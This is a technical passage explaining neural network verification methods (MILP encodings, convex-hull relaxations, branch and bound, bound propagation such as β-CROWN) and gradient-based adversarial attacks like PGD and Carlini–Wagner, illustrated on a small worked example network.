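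Interval bounds loosen further with depth. For example, a layer might have neurons with 50 inputs each, 25 with weight 0.2 and 25 with weight −0.2, and no bias. If each input ranges from 0 to u, interval arithmetic bounds the pre-activation between −5u and 5u, and so the output between 0 and 5u. The upper bound grows fivefold with each layer, and after ten such layers it is almost ten million times the original. To reach it, every neuron would need its inputs with positive weights at their maximum and those with negative weights at zero. Neurons in a layer share their inputs, so they usually can't all meet this condition at once.

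Optimisation-based bound tightening accounts for some of these dependencies by solving two linear programs for each neuron, to maximise and minimise its pre-activation subject to the relaxed constraints of the earlier layers. Suppose the example network had another layer containing a neuron with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1.2. Interval arithmetic adds the separate maxima of h₁ and h₂, which are both 1, and gives an upper limit of 0.8. Under the big-M relaxation, h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.5, which lowers the limit to 0.3. But h₁ and h₂ are never on together, because that would require x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both to exceed 1, and hence x₁ to exceed 1. Their sum is therefore at most 1, so the true limit is −0.2 and the neuron is always off. Neither method proves this, so the model would keep an unnecessary on/off variable.

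Plate and colleagues measured the effect on 1,080 small networks, each trained to imitate one of three standard test functions of two variables. Compared with interval arithmetic, tightening roughly halved the average width of the ranges and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. In one network with ten hidden layers, it made the limits in the last layer about a hundred times smaller, but the limits still grew exponentially with depth.

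How much computation to spend on tightening the bounds is a matter of judgement. Fischetti and Jo keep the on/off variables as integers when bounding each neuron, which gives tighter bounds but requires solving small MILPs, each with a five-minute time limit. Plate and colleagues rule this out for their own tests because the extra computation soon takes more time than it saves later. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve a linear program only if the neuron might still be unstable. If the upper bound is already below zero, refining it further gains nothing. Tsay and colleagues allow five seconds for each linear program and note that those within a layer can be solved in parallel.

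Plate and colleagues also reduce the constants without tightening anything. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing the matching weights in the next layer by c cancels the change. They choose these factors to make the weights small overall, which shrinks the limits in the hidden layers about as much as bound tightening does. But rescaling only changes the units in which a neuron's output is measured, so it cannot improve the root bound by itself, and the limits on the network's output do not change. Any benefit must come from the solver working with smaller numbers. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) lists such exact transformations among several current lines of work, along with encodings that write a function as the difference of two convex ones.

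### The tightest constraints for a single neuron

Even with perfect limits, the big-M relaxation is loose, because its constraints contain the inputs only through their weighted sum. At (1, 0), where z₁ is 0, the relaxation allows an output of 0.75, because z₁ = 0 is a mixture of 75% z₁ = 1, where the output is 1, and 25% z₁ = −3, where the output is 0. But z₁ equals 1 only at the input (1, 1) and −3 only at (−1, −1), and mixing those inputs in the same proportions gives (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 0).

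A neuron's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all of its real combinations of inputs and output. It treats each input separately, so it excludes mixtures of this kind. Anderson and colleagues found a complete list of inequalities for it, assuming that each input x_i has its own range. Write l_i for the end of the range that makes w_i·x_i smallest and u_i for the end that makes it largest. For every subset I of the inputs, the hull requires

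h ≤ (sum over i in I of w_i·(x_i − l_i·(1 − a))) + (b + sum over i not in I of w_i·u_i)·a.

If I is empty, this is the big-M constraint h ≤ U·a. If I contains every input, it is the other one, h ≤ z − L·(1 − a). The big-M formulation therefore uses two of the inequalities and leaves out the rest. For h₁, the two missing ones are

- h₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 − a₁
- h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 − a₁

At (1, 0) with a₁ = 0.75, the second of these limits h₁ to 0.25, which rules out the false value of 0.75.

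Combining the missing inequalities with h₁ ≤ a₁ removes the on/off variable and leaves h₁ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 and h₁ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2. For h₂ the limits are (x₁ + 1)/2 and (1 − x₂)/2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a general description of the hull in this form, for verifiers that use only the relaxation and need no whole-number variable.

Adding the limits that contain x₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, and adding those that contain x₁ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. The margin is therefore at most 1.5 − 0.5x₁ when x₁ is positive and at most 1.5 + 2.5x₁ when it is negative. The bound is largest at x₁ = 0, where both expressions equal 1.5, so the root bound is 1.5. The relaxation reaches this value only at (0, 0), which happens to be the original input.

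| Encoding | Largest margin | Where it occurs | h₁ and h₂ there | Real margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M relaxation | 2.5 | the right-hand edge, e.g. (1, 0) | 0.75 and 0.75 | −2 |
| Single-neuron hulls | 1.5 | (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Exact network | 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 |

The hulls remove two thirds of the gap between the big-M bound and the true maximum. They also imply that h₁ + h₂ is at most 1, so the extra neuron, with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1.2, is always inactive.

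The remaining gap comes from treating the neurons one at a time. At (0, 0), h₁ can output 0.5 as a mixture of half (1, 1) and half (−1, −1), and h₂ can output 0.5 as a mixture of half (1, −1) and half (−1, 1). No single mixture of inputs gives both neurons an output of 0.5 at (0, 0) and satisfies h₃ = 1 − x₁. Anderson and colleagues warn that combining the tightest formulation of each neuron need not give the tightest formulation of the network. A hull for the whole network would close the gap, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that finding this tightest relaxation is no easier than solving the original problem.

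The hull's advantage over big-M grows with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues describe a neuron that adds its inputs, each between −γ and γ. When half the inputs are at γ and the other half at −γ, the sum is 0, and the hull allows only the correct output of 0 because it is exact at every corner of the box of inputs. The big-M relaxation allows an output of γ times half the number of inputs, which is 39.2 for 784 inputs and γ = 0.1.

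A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, one for each subset of its inputs, and no solver can hold 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. Anderson and colleagues start from big-M and add inequalities only when a relaxed solution violates them. Finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs, because each input adds either w_i·(x_i − l_i·(1 − a)) or w_i·u_i·a to the right-hand side, and the tightest inequality takes the smaller of the two. For h₁ at (1, 0) with a₁ = 0.75, the choice for x₁ is between 1.25 and 0.75, and for x₂ between 0.25 and 0.75. Taking the smaller values and adding b·a₁ = −0.75 gives a right-hand side of 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.25. In the example network, adding only this inequality and its counterpart for h₂ lowers the root bound from 2.5 to 1.5.

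The hull can also be written in a short form that uses more unknowns. This form gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs, and the copies soon outnumber everything else in the model.

### Splitting a neuron's inputs into groups

Tsay and colleagues' partition formulation lies between big-M and the hull. It divides a neuron's inputs into N groups and works with each group's share of the weighted sum, s_n, instead of each input. It then splits each share into an "on" part and an "off" part, s_n = p_n + q_n, and requires

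- h = (p₁ + … + p_N) + b·a, with h ≥ 0
- (q₁ + … + q_N) + b·(1 − a) ≤ 0
- L_n·a ≤ p_n ≤ U_n·a for every group
- L_n·(1 − a) ≤ q_n ≤ U_n·(1 − a) for every group

where L_n and U_n are the limits of s_n. When a = 1, every q_n is 0, so each p_n equals s_n and h equals the pre-activation, which must be at least 0. When a = 0, every p_n is 0, so h is 0 and the pre-activation must be 0 or less. This makes the formulation exact for any number of groups. Since q_n = s_n − p_n, it needs only N extra unknowns per neuron.

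The number of groups affects only the relaxation. Tsay and colleagues prove that eliminating the extra unknowns leaves the hull inequalities for only the subsets I made up of whole groups. N groups give 2^N such subsets. With one group, these are the empty set and the full set, so the relaxation is equivalent to big-M. With one group per input, they include every subset, which gives the hull. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation strictly tighter. Each neuron in the example network has two inputs, so the only options are one group, which gives a root bound of 2.5, and two groups, which give 1.5.

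The cost shows in a more realistic network, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Formulation | Upper limits on h, per first-layer neuron | Continuous unknowns in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 2 | 984 |
| Two groups | equivalent to 4 | 1,384 |
| Four groups | equivalent to 16 | 1,784 |
| One group per input | equivalent to 2⁷⁸⁴ | 89,384 |

A tighter relaxation leaves fewer cases to examine, but a larger model makes each case take longer. In Tsay and colleagues' tests, using a few groups usually worked better than either extreme, although the best number varied between networks.

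The choice of groups also matters. Suppose four inputs between 0 and 1 have weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If each group contains one small and one large weight, its share ranges from 0 to 101. The large weight accounts for nearly all of that range, so the limits barely constrain the input with the small weight. Grouping equal weights together gives ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 200, and both inputs in a group count equally. Tsay and colleagues therefore sort the weights and cut the sorted list into groups of equal size, which worked better than grouping at random or deliberately mixing large and small weights.

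Groups also work well with optimisation-based tightening, which can compute L_n and U_n, the limits on a group's share, from the set of allowed inputs. These limits can therefore account for an l1 bound on the total change, whereas the hull of Anderson and colleagues uses only a separate range for each input.

### Activations other than ReLU

The same approach works for any activation function made of straight pieces. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, needs only one on/off variable. A clipped ReLU, which also stops rising at a fixed ceiling, needs two, but the ceiling keeps the limits from growing with depth. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extends the single-neuron hull to any piecewise linear activation, including the step functions of networks that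 store values in only a few bits. A MILP can't represent a step function's jump exactly, so the model lets the neuron take either value there. A solution that sits exactly on a jump may therefore not be a real output of the network.

Smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh have no exact MILP encoding, but short straight pieces can approximate them. Pieces 0.25 wide follow tanh to within about 0.006. Covering the range from −4 to 4 takes 32 of them, and every neuron needs variables to select the right piece. The solver then finds the optimum of the approximate network. The solver's proof applies to the original network only if it also accounts for the approximation error, which can grow from layer to layer.

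A second option is to enclose the curve between a convex function below and a concave one above. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the tightest such pair gives the convex hull of the activation's graph. This yields a valid upper bound on the original network's margin, but the input that attains the bound in the relaxation may not attain it in the network, as happened with (1, 0) in the big-M relaxation. Global nonlinear solvers, such as MAiNGO, can narrow the gap between the relaxation and the network by splitting the variables' ranges and enclosing each part of the curve more closely.

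### Software that builds the model

Several packages now write these constraints automatically from a trained network. OMLT, a Python package, accepts neural networks and gradient-boosted trees and builds the optimization model in Pyomo, a modelling language that works with different solvers. The packages gurobi-machinelearning and PySCIPOpt-ML write the constraints for the solvers Gurobi and SCIP, respectively. Plate and colleagues report that all three packages accept models trained in common frameworks such as Keras or PyTorch, while the older reluMIP accepts only Keras and TensorFlow models. GAMSPy, the Python interface to the GAMS modelling system, also has ready-made formulations for network layers and activations.

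The classifier in Gurobi's example ends in a softmax layer, which the package can't translate automatically. The example therefore replaces softmax with the identity function before building the optimization model, so that the network outputs logits, and restores softmax afterwards.

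## How does a solver find the optimum and prove that nothing is worse?

The big-M relaxation of the example network has a maximum of 2.5, but the best real input has a margin of 1. General MILP solvers and most specialised network verifiers close this kind of gap with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, computes an upper bound for each case and discards those that can't beat the best input found so far.

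### The steps

1. Solve the relaxation. Its maximum is an upper bound on the margin of every input in the case. If the constraints contradict each other, the case contains no inputs and the solver discards it.
2. Run the real network on the input from the relaxed solution. The resulting margin is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the solver keeps the best input it has found.
3. If the case's upper bound is no higher than the best margin found, discard the case.
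4. Otherwise, choose a neuron that could still be on or off and split the case in two. One new case requires z ≤ 0 and sets h = 0, and the other requires z ≥ 0 and sets h = z.
5. Use the new constraint to tighten the limits of the other neurons, some of which may become stable.
6. Repeat with another open case. Stop when no cases remain, when the two bounds are close enough or when time runs out.

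The search always ends eventually, because each split fixes one more neuron. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the relaxation is exact. But n unstable neurons can lead to 2ⁿ such cases, so the method is only practical when the bounds are tight enough to discard most of them early.

### A proof for the example network

The first lower bound is −1.5, the margin of the original input (0, 0). Suppose the relaxation returns (1, 0), one of the points where it reaches 2.5. The real margin there is −2, so (0, 0) remains the best input found so far. The neuron h₃ is stable, so the solver can split on either h₁ or h₂. It splits on h₁.

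With h₁ off, the margin is −1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 3h₂. The top of the triangle for the second neuron gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/4, so the margin is at most 0.25x₁ − 0.75x₂. This bound has a maximum of 1 at (1, −1). The real margin there is also 1, so the lower bound rises to 1.

When h₁ is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Neither coordinate can exceed 1, so neither can be negative. The pre-activation of h₂, x₁ − x₂ − 1, is therefore at most 0, so h₂ is off. The margin becomes −4.5 + 2.5x₁ + 3x₂, which is largest at (1, 1), where it also equals 1.

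| Case | Upper bound | Input | Real margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 2.5 | (1, 0) | −2 |
| h₁ off | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| h₁ on, old limits for h₂ | 2.5 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ on, tightened limits for h₂ | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

Neither case allows a margin above 1, so both inputs are optimal. The proof takes only one split because the solver tightens the limits of h₂. With the old limits, the relaxation would let h₂ output 0.5 at (1, 1), the bound would stay at 2.5, and the solver would have to split on h₂ as well.

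If the first relaxation had returned the corner (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), the solver would have had an optimal input from the start, but it would still have needed the split to prove that the input was optimal.

### What an unfinished run proves

If the solver runs out of time, the overall upper bound is the highest bound of any open case, or the best margin found if that is higher. In the example, a run that stops after the h₁-off case has a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 2.5, because the unexamined case keeps the bound of the problem it was split from. The solver has found an optimal input but hasn't proved it optimal. It has proved that any input with a margin above 1 would need h₁ to be on.

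The overall upper bound can't fall until the solver deals with the open case that has the highest bound. A run can therefore close thousands of other cases without lowering the overall bound.

### When only the sign matters

Verification needs only the sign of the largest margin, so in the example it stops at (1, −1). It doesn't check the case with h₁ on, so it doesn't establish whether some other input has a margin as high as 2.5.

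The solver can also stop early on a safe network. At radius 0.7, the pre-activations of h₁ and h₂ range from −2.4 to 0.4, and the relaxation has a maximum of −0.05. Because this is negative, it proves without any splits that k cannot outscore j. The true maximum is −0.65, so the bound understates the network's safety margin by 0.6.

### Bounding a case by substitution

A general MILP solver usually solves a linear program for each case, which is slow for a large network and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Many specialised verifiers use bound propagation instead. They write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and replace each output with a linear bound in terms of its pre-activation. They then write each pre-activation in terms of the previous layer's outputs and repeat until only the pixels remain. The result is a linear function of the pixels, and its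 maximum over an l∞ box can be computed in one pass.

The example network's root bound came from this kind of substitution. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with the tops of their triangles gave a margin of at most 1.5 + x₁, and so at most 2.5. A neuron with a negative weight must be replaced with a lower line instead, and any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. The best slope depends on the rest of the expression. If z ranges from −3 to 1, the maximum of −h is 0. Setting α = 0 gives this bound exactly, while α = 1 gives 3. The maximum of z − h is also 0, but for this expression α = 1 gives the exact bound and α = 0 gives 1. CROWN, an early method of this kind, sets the slopes by a fixed rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent.

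Neither method makes full use of the constraints that splitting adds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the example, the case with h₁ on requires z₁ ≥ 0. Adding β·z₁ to z₂ therefore cannot lower it, so any upper limit on z₂ + β·z₁ is also an upper limit on z₂. With β = 0, the limit over the whole square is 1. With β = 1, the sum is z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 2, which is never above 0, so h₂ is off in this case.

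Every allowed value of α and β gives a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting them at any time. With the best values, the bound equals that of the linear program with the same limits on the hidden neurons. If increasing β lowers the bound without limit, the case contains no inputs. At radius 0.9, for example, this happens in the case where h₁ and h₂ are both on, which is impossible because z₁ + z₂ is at most −0.2.

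Wang and colleagues compared their method with BaBSR, a verifier that solves a linear program for each case, on 100 problems for a small image classifier. BaBSR examined about 1,000 cases per problem, took an average of 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. Their method examined about 208,000 cases per problem, took an average of 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It spent roughly 0.6 milliseconds on each case, compared with 2.3 seconds for BaBSR, although the two ran on different hardware.

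Splitting makes a large difference even when a run stops early. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, CROWN without splitting proved 1.0% of 200 test images safe at an l∞ radius of 0.3. Wang and colleagues' method, which uses splitting, proved 70.5% safe in an average of 21 seconds per image. No verifier could exceed 76.5%, because attacks had succeeded on the remaining images.

These methods form the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025. It also uses cutting planes, branching for activations other than ReLU, and a MILP formulation for smaller networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

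### Cutting planes and joint bounds

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that keeps every real solution but removes some of the relaxation's false ones. In the example, h₁ and h₂ never both have a positive output, so the solver can add the cutting plane a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 for their on/off variables. This lowers the root bound from 2.5 to 1.5, the same improvement the single-neuron hulls gave.

MILP solvers have long generated cuts automatically, but early bound propagation could not use them. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts from a MILP solver to the GPU computation. These cuts are generic, and according to the paper, methods designed for neural networks might find stronger ones. BICCOS, a later component of α,β-CROWN, derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

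*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) derives inequalities that bound several neurons jointly. In the example, the triangles give h₁ − z₁/4 ≤ 0.75 and h₂ − z₂/4 ≤ 0.75, so the two left-hand sides sum to at most 1.5. To find a tighter limit, the method bounds the sum for every on/off combination of the two neurons and keeps the largest bound.

| h₁ | h₂ | Largest value of h₁ + h₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/4 |
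|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 1 |
| on | on | 0 |

The joint limit is therefore 1. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 2, this gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2. Substituting this into the margin gives an upper bound of x₁, which is at most 1. This proves the optimum without any splits.

Computing joint bounds for every group of neurons in a large network would take too long. Shmuel and Katz select only two or three neurons from one layer at a time, using a score adapted from branching rules, and do this only before the search begins. They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that builds on Reluplex. The modified verifier solved 301 of 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, compared with 202 for the original Marabou and 94 for a version that computed joint bounds for nearly all the neurons. On one network with multiplication and softmax layers, the more thorough version solved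 all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29.

### Choosing which neuron to split

A poor split near the start adds a lot of computation because the search repeats the wasted work in every case below it. The BaBSR branching rule quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and chooses the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates to shortlist splits, then tries each one and measures the actual improvement.

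*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trials to two levels of splits, but only near the top of the search tree. Its scores favour splits that help both cases, because the solver has to finish both. In Marabou, if a split fixes a neurons in one case and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that fixes five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while one that fixes nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8.

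A trial split can also stabilise other neurons. The previous section added a neuron with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1.2 to the example network, and the big-M relaxation could not prove that this neuron was always off. If h₁ is off, the pre-activation is at most −0.2, because h₂ is at most 1. If h₁ is on, h₂ is off and the pre-activation is again at most −0.2. The added neuron is off in both cases, so the solver can remove its on/off variable without splitting on it. Davis and colleagues use this deduction in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN.

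When Marabou used the BaBSR rule, lookahead raised the number of problems it solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. On ordinary MNIST networks the difference was small, and Marabou occasionally solved slightly fewer problems with lookahead. α,β-CROWN solved the problems that needed branch and bound 15% to 24% faster on average with lookahead. Lookahead works best on hard problems. It cut the time for one from 538 seconds to 66, but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

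### Shrinking the input region

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the constraints from the search to remove parts of the input region. In the example, turning h₁ on requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since neither coordinate can exceed 1, both must be at least 0, and the square from −1 to 1 shrinks to the square from 0 to 1. There, the pre-activation of h₂ is at most 0, so h₂ is off. This way of shrinking the region, called relaxed clipping, uses a simple formula for each coordinate. The program can then recalculate every neuron's limits from the linear bounds it has already stored.

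Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron's limits, using multipliers like β. These limits can be tighter than those computed over the clipped square, because the square still contains inputs that violate the constraint. For example, x₁ + x₂ can be as low as 0 in the square, but is at least 1 for inputs that satisfy the constraint. One round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a commercial linear-programming solver that stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

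The bounds on the output supply further constraints. For example, to check whether the margin can exceed 1, the program can use the root bound of 1.5 + x₁ to discard every input with x₁ ≤ −0.5 before splitting.

| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network controllers | Cases | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| | Seconds | 115 | 98 | 84 |
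| Aircraft collision avoidance | Cases | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| | Seconds | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| Computer-system components | Cases | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |
| | Seconds | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

These are totals for each benchmark. The relaxed version also applies clipping after each split instead of before it. Complete clipping cut the number of cases on the controller benchmark by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each case took longer. It nearly doubled the running time on the computer-system benchmark. It was more useful on two hard drone-controller problems, which α,β-CROWN solved in about 22 and 29 hours with complete clipping but could not finish in three days without clipping. The gains were smaller on image classifiers, with 140 properties verified on one benchmark instead of 135.

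### Skipping steps in the search tree

Each split usually lowers the upper bound, so along any path down the search tree the bound normally drops below zero at some depth, and the verifier can stop there. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every depth until it reaches that point. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the depth and jumps to it. For example, if the bound starts at 8 and falls to 4 after four splits, it is falling by 1 per split and should reach zero after eight. The program tests the eighth level next and corrects the estimate if it is wrong. It still has to examine the opposite side of every split it makes, so the only work it avoids is computing the intermediate bounds.

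The method relies on the bound falling fairly steadily. In α,β-CROWN, re-optimising the slopes can occasionally raise the bound, but in four of the five networks Ren and colleagues tested, it never rose along at least 97% of the paths. In the fifth, it never rose along 72% of them. Across 500 problems, their method was 17% to 29% faster than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. The largest time saving was 45%. In the worst case, the method was 17% slower because it overshot and had to go back. A simpler version that doubled the length of each jump saved only about 4%.

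### When only a few pixels may change

A verifier can also split a problem by which pixels change, instead of by neurons. Some attacks may change a limited number of pixels by any amount, which is a limit on the l0 norm of the change. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, so a verifier can't check each set separately.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes each case by a focus set of pixels and a level, which is the number of changes reserved for that set. If five pixels may change and the level is 2, at most three of them can lie outside the focus set. To bound a case, the program calculates how much each pixel could add to a linear bound on the margin, then picks the largest contributions the case allows. Suppose four pixels could add 5, 4, 2 and 1, and two may change. The two changes can add at most 9, or at most 6 in the case that reserves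 one of them for the last pixel.

The program can split a case by reserving a change for one more pixel, or by replacing a large focus set with several smaller, overlapping ones. At level 2, for example, every pair of pixels from the original set must appear together in at least one smaller set. The program first tests a sample of cases to estimate which approach will be faster. If it has fixed the locations of all the changes and still can't prove the case safe, it passes the case to a MILP solver.

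With five changed pixels and a 30-minute limit, the method proved 641 of 740 images safe, while the two strongest earlier verifiers proved 375 and 100. These totals exclude images for which an attack had already succeeded. On convolutional networks, much of the gain came from processing many cases at once on the GPU, which the closest competitor could not do.

### Finding the optimum with a yes/no verifier

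Most specialised verifiers only answer yes-or-no questions, but binary search lets them find the largest margin too. To test whether the margin can exceed a threshold t, the program subtracts t from it, which changes only one constant in the last layer. A "yes" raises the lower bound to t, or to the margin of the returned input if that is higher, and a "no" lowers the upper bound to t.

In the example, the search starts with a lower bound of −1.5, the margin of the original input, and an upper bound of 2.5, the root bound. The first query shows that the margin can exceed 0.5. The next two show that it cannot exceed 1.5 or 1, so the maximum lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the original gap of 4 until it is below 0.0001 takes 16 queries. Queries with thresholds just above the true maximum tend to be the hardest, because the verifier needs a nearly exact upper bound to prove that the margin cannot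 exceed the threshold.

Strong and colleagues changed Marabou to keep searching after it finds a counterexample, to avoid repeating work between queries. The program records the counterexample's margin as the new threshold and uses it to discard cases in the same search tree.

They compared this version both with repeated queries to the original Marabou and with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP-based verifier. Each run had a two-hour limit.

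| Problem | Total | Modified Marabou | Repeated queries | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin, collision avoidance | 180 | 97 | 82 | 90 |
| Largest output, aircraft taxiing | 180 | 126 | 120 | 180 |
| Minimum distortion, collision avoidance | 225 | 174 | 123 | 138 |
| Minimum distortion, MNIST | 200 | 14 | 29 | 61 |

The modified version solved more problems than repeated queries in three of the four groups. On MNIST it solved only half as many, and Strong and colleagues could not explain why. MIPVerify was the best of the three on the networks that take images as input, and the modified Marabou was the best on the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs.

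## What do gradient-based attacks do, and what do their results guarantee?

A gradient-based attack searches for an input with a high loss but does not compute an upper bound on the loss. The loss may be the margin, cross-entropy or any other score that tends to rise as the network gets closer to a mistake. Its gradient with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient and takes about as much computation as running the network once or twice.

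### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step under the l∞ norm:

x = x̄ + ε·sign(∇L(x̄))

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and the sign function replaces each entry with 1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full radius, however small its gradient, because the l∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately. The attack then clips any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1.

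Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the update rule

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

where xᵗ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π replaces an input that has left the allowed region with the nearest allowed one. Under the l∞ norm, this only means clipping each pixel to its own interval. Under the l2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shortens any total change longer than ε.

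Most evaluations start PGD at a random point within the radius, repeat it from other random points (random restarts) and keep the best result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran PGD on a collection of clothing images with typical settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius, and three restarts.

### Attacks built on logit differences

The Carlini–Wagner attack addresses the minimum-distortion problem. For a chosen class k, its l2 version minimises

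‖x − x̄‖₂² + c·max(0, largest other logit − f_k(x))

The second term is zero once k has the highest logit, and the constant c sets its weight against the distance. If c is too small, the search stays near the original and never reaches class k, while if c is too large, the search puts misclassification ahead of distance and ends with a bigger change than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. It also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

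Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses in place of the second term. The logit difference was the most effective, beating cross-entropy, the least effective, by a factor of three. Three losses computed from softmax probabilities often found no adversarial example. With the tanh substitution and the hardest target class, they succeeded on only 17% to 24% of MNIST images, while the logit difference succeeded on all of them. Carlini and Wagner think cross-entropy did poorly because no single c could balance the two terms throughout the search. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The logit of the target class changes almost linearly between those two points.

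Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings under the name AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, with cross-entropy as the loss
- Auto-PGD with a rescaled logit difference as the loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, again for nine wrong classes
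- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs but no gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the radius. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best input found so far.

The rescaled loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Its untargeted version subtracts the correct class's logit from the largest wrong logit to get a margin, then divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 4 and 1, with the correct class first, the margin is −1 and the DLR is −1/4. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes the margin to −10 but leaves the DLR at −1/4, so the scale of the logits can't disrupt the attack.

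Dividing also changes which input has the highest score. Suppose two inputs both have a correct logit of 0. Wrong logits of 10 and −5 give the first a margin of 10 and a DLR of 10/15, or 0.67. Wrong logits of 1 and 0.5 give the second a margin of 1 and a DLR of 1. Maximising the DLR would select the second input, despite its smaller margin. Both inputs are adversarial, so the choice doesn't affect verification, but it does affect the search for an optimal adversarial example.

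Attacks use logit differences because the sign of the difference shows whether the network has made a mistake, and the difference doesn't flatten out when the network is confident. If the attack keeps the wrong class k fixed and uses f_k(x) − f_j(x) as its loss, its objective is the same as that of the optimal adversary problem.

### Gradient ascent on the example network

On the example network, a MILP solver and PGD can return different answers when maximising the same margin. At the original input (0, 0), h₁ and h₂ are off and h₃ is on, so the margin is −1.5 − 0.5x₁ and its gradient is (−0.5, 0). The one-step method moves to (−1, 0), where the margin is −1. PGD ends up there too, because the gradient still points left and the projection cancels any further step. The attack fails, although the margin is 1 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). Switching to cross-entropy doesn't help, because with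 two classes it increases with the margin.

Random starts sometimes do better. The neuron h₁ is on in a triangle that covers an eighth of the square, at the top right. The gradient there is (2.5, 3), so PGD climbs to (1, 1). In the matching triangle at the bottom right, h₂ is on, the gradient is (2.5, −3) and PGD climbs to (1, −1). From anywhere else, PGD moves left and finishes with a margin of −1. A quarter of uniform random starts therefore reach an optimum with small steps, and larger steps make no difference in this network.

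| Independent random starts | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

Ten starts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. We can calculate this only because we know the whole margin. In a real evaluation, nobody knows what share of starts would succeed, so we can't convert a run of failures into a probability that the network is safe.

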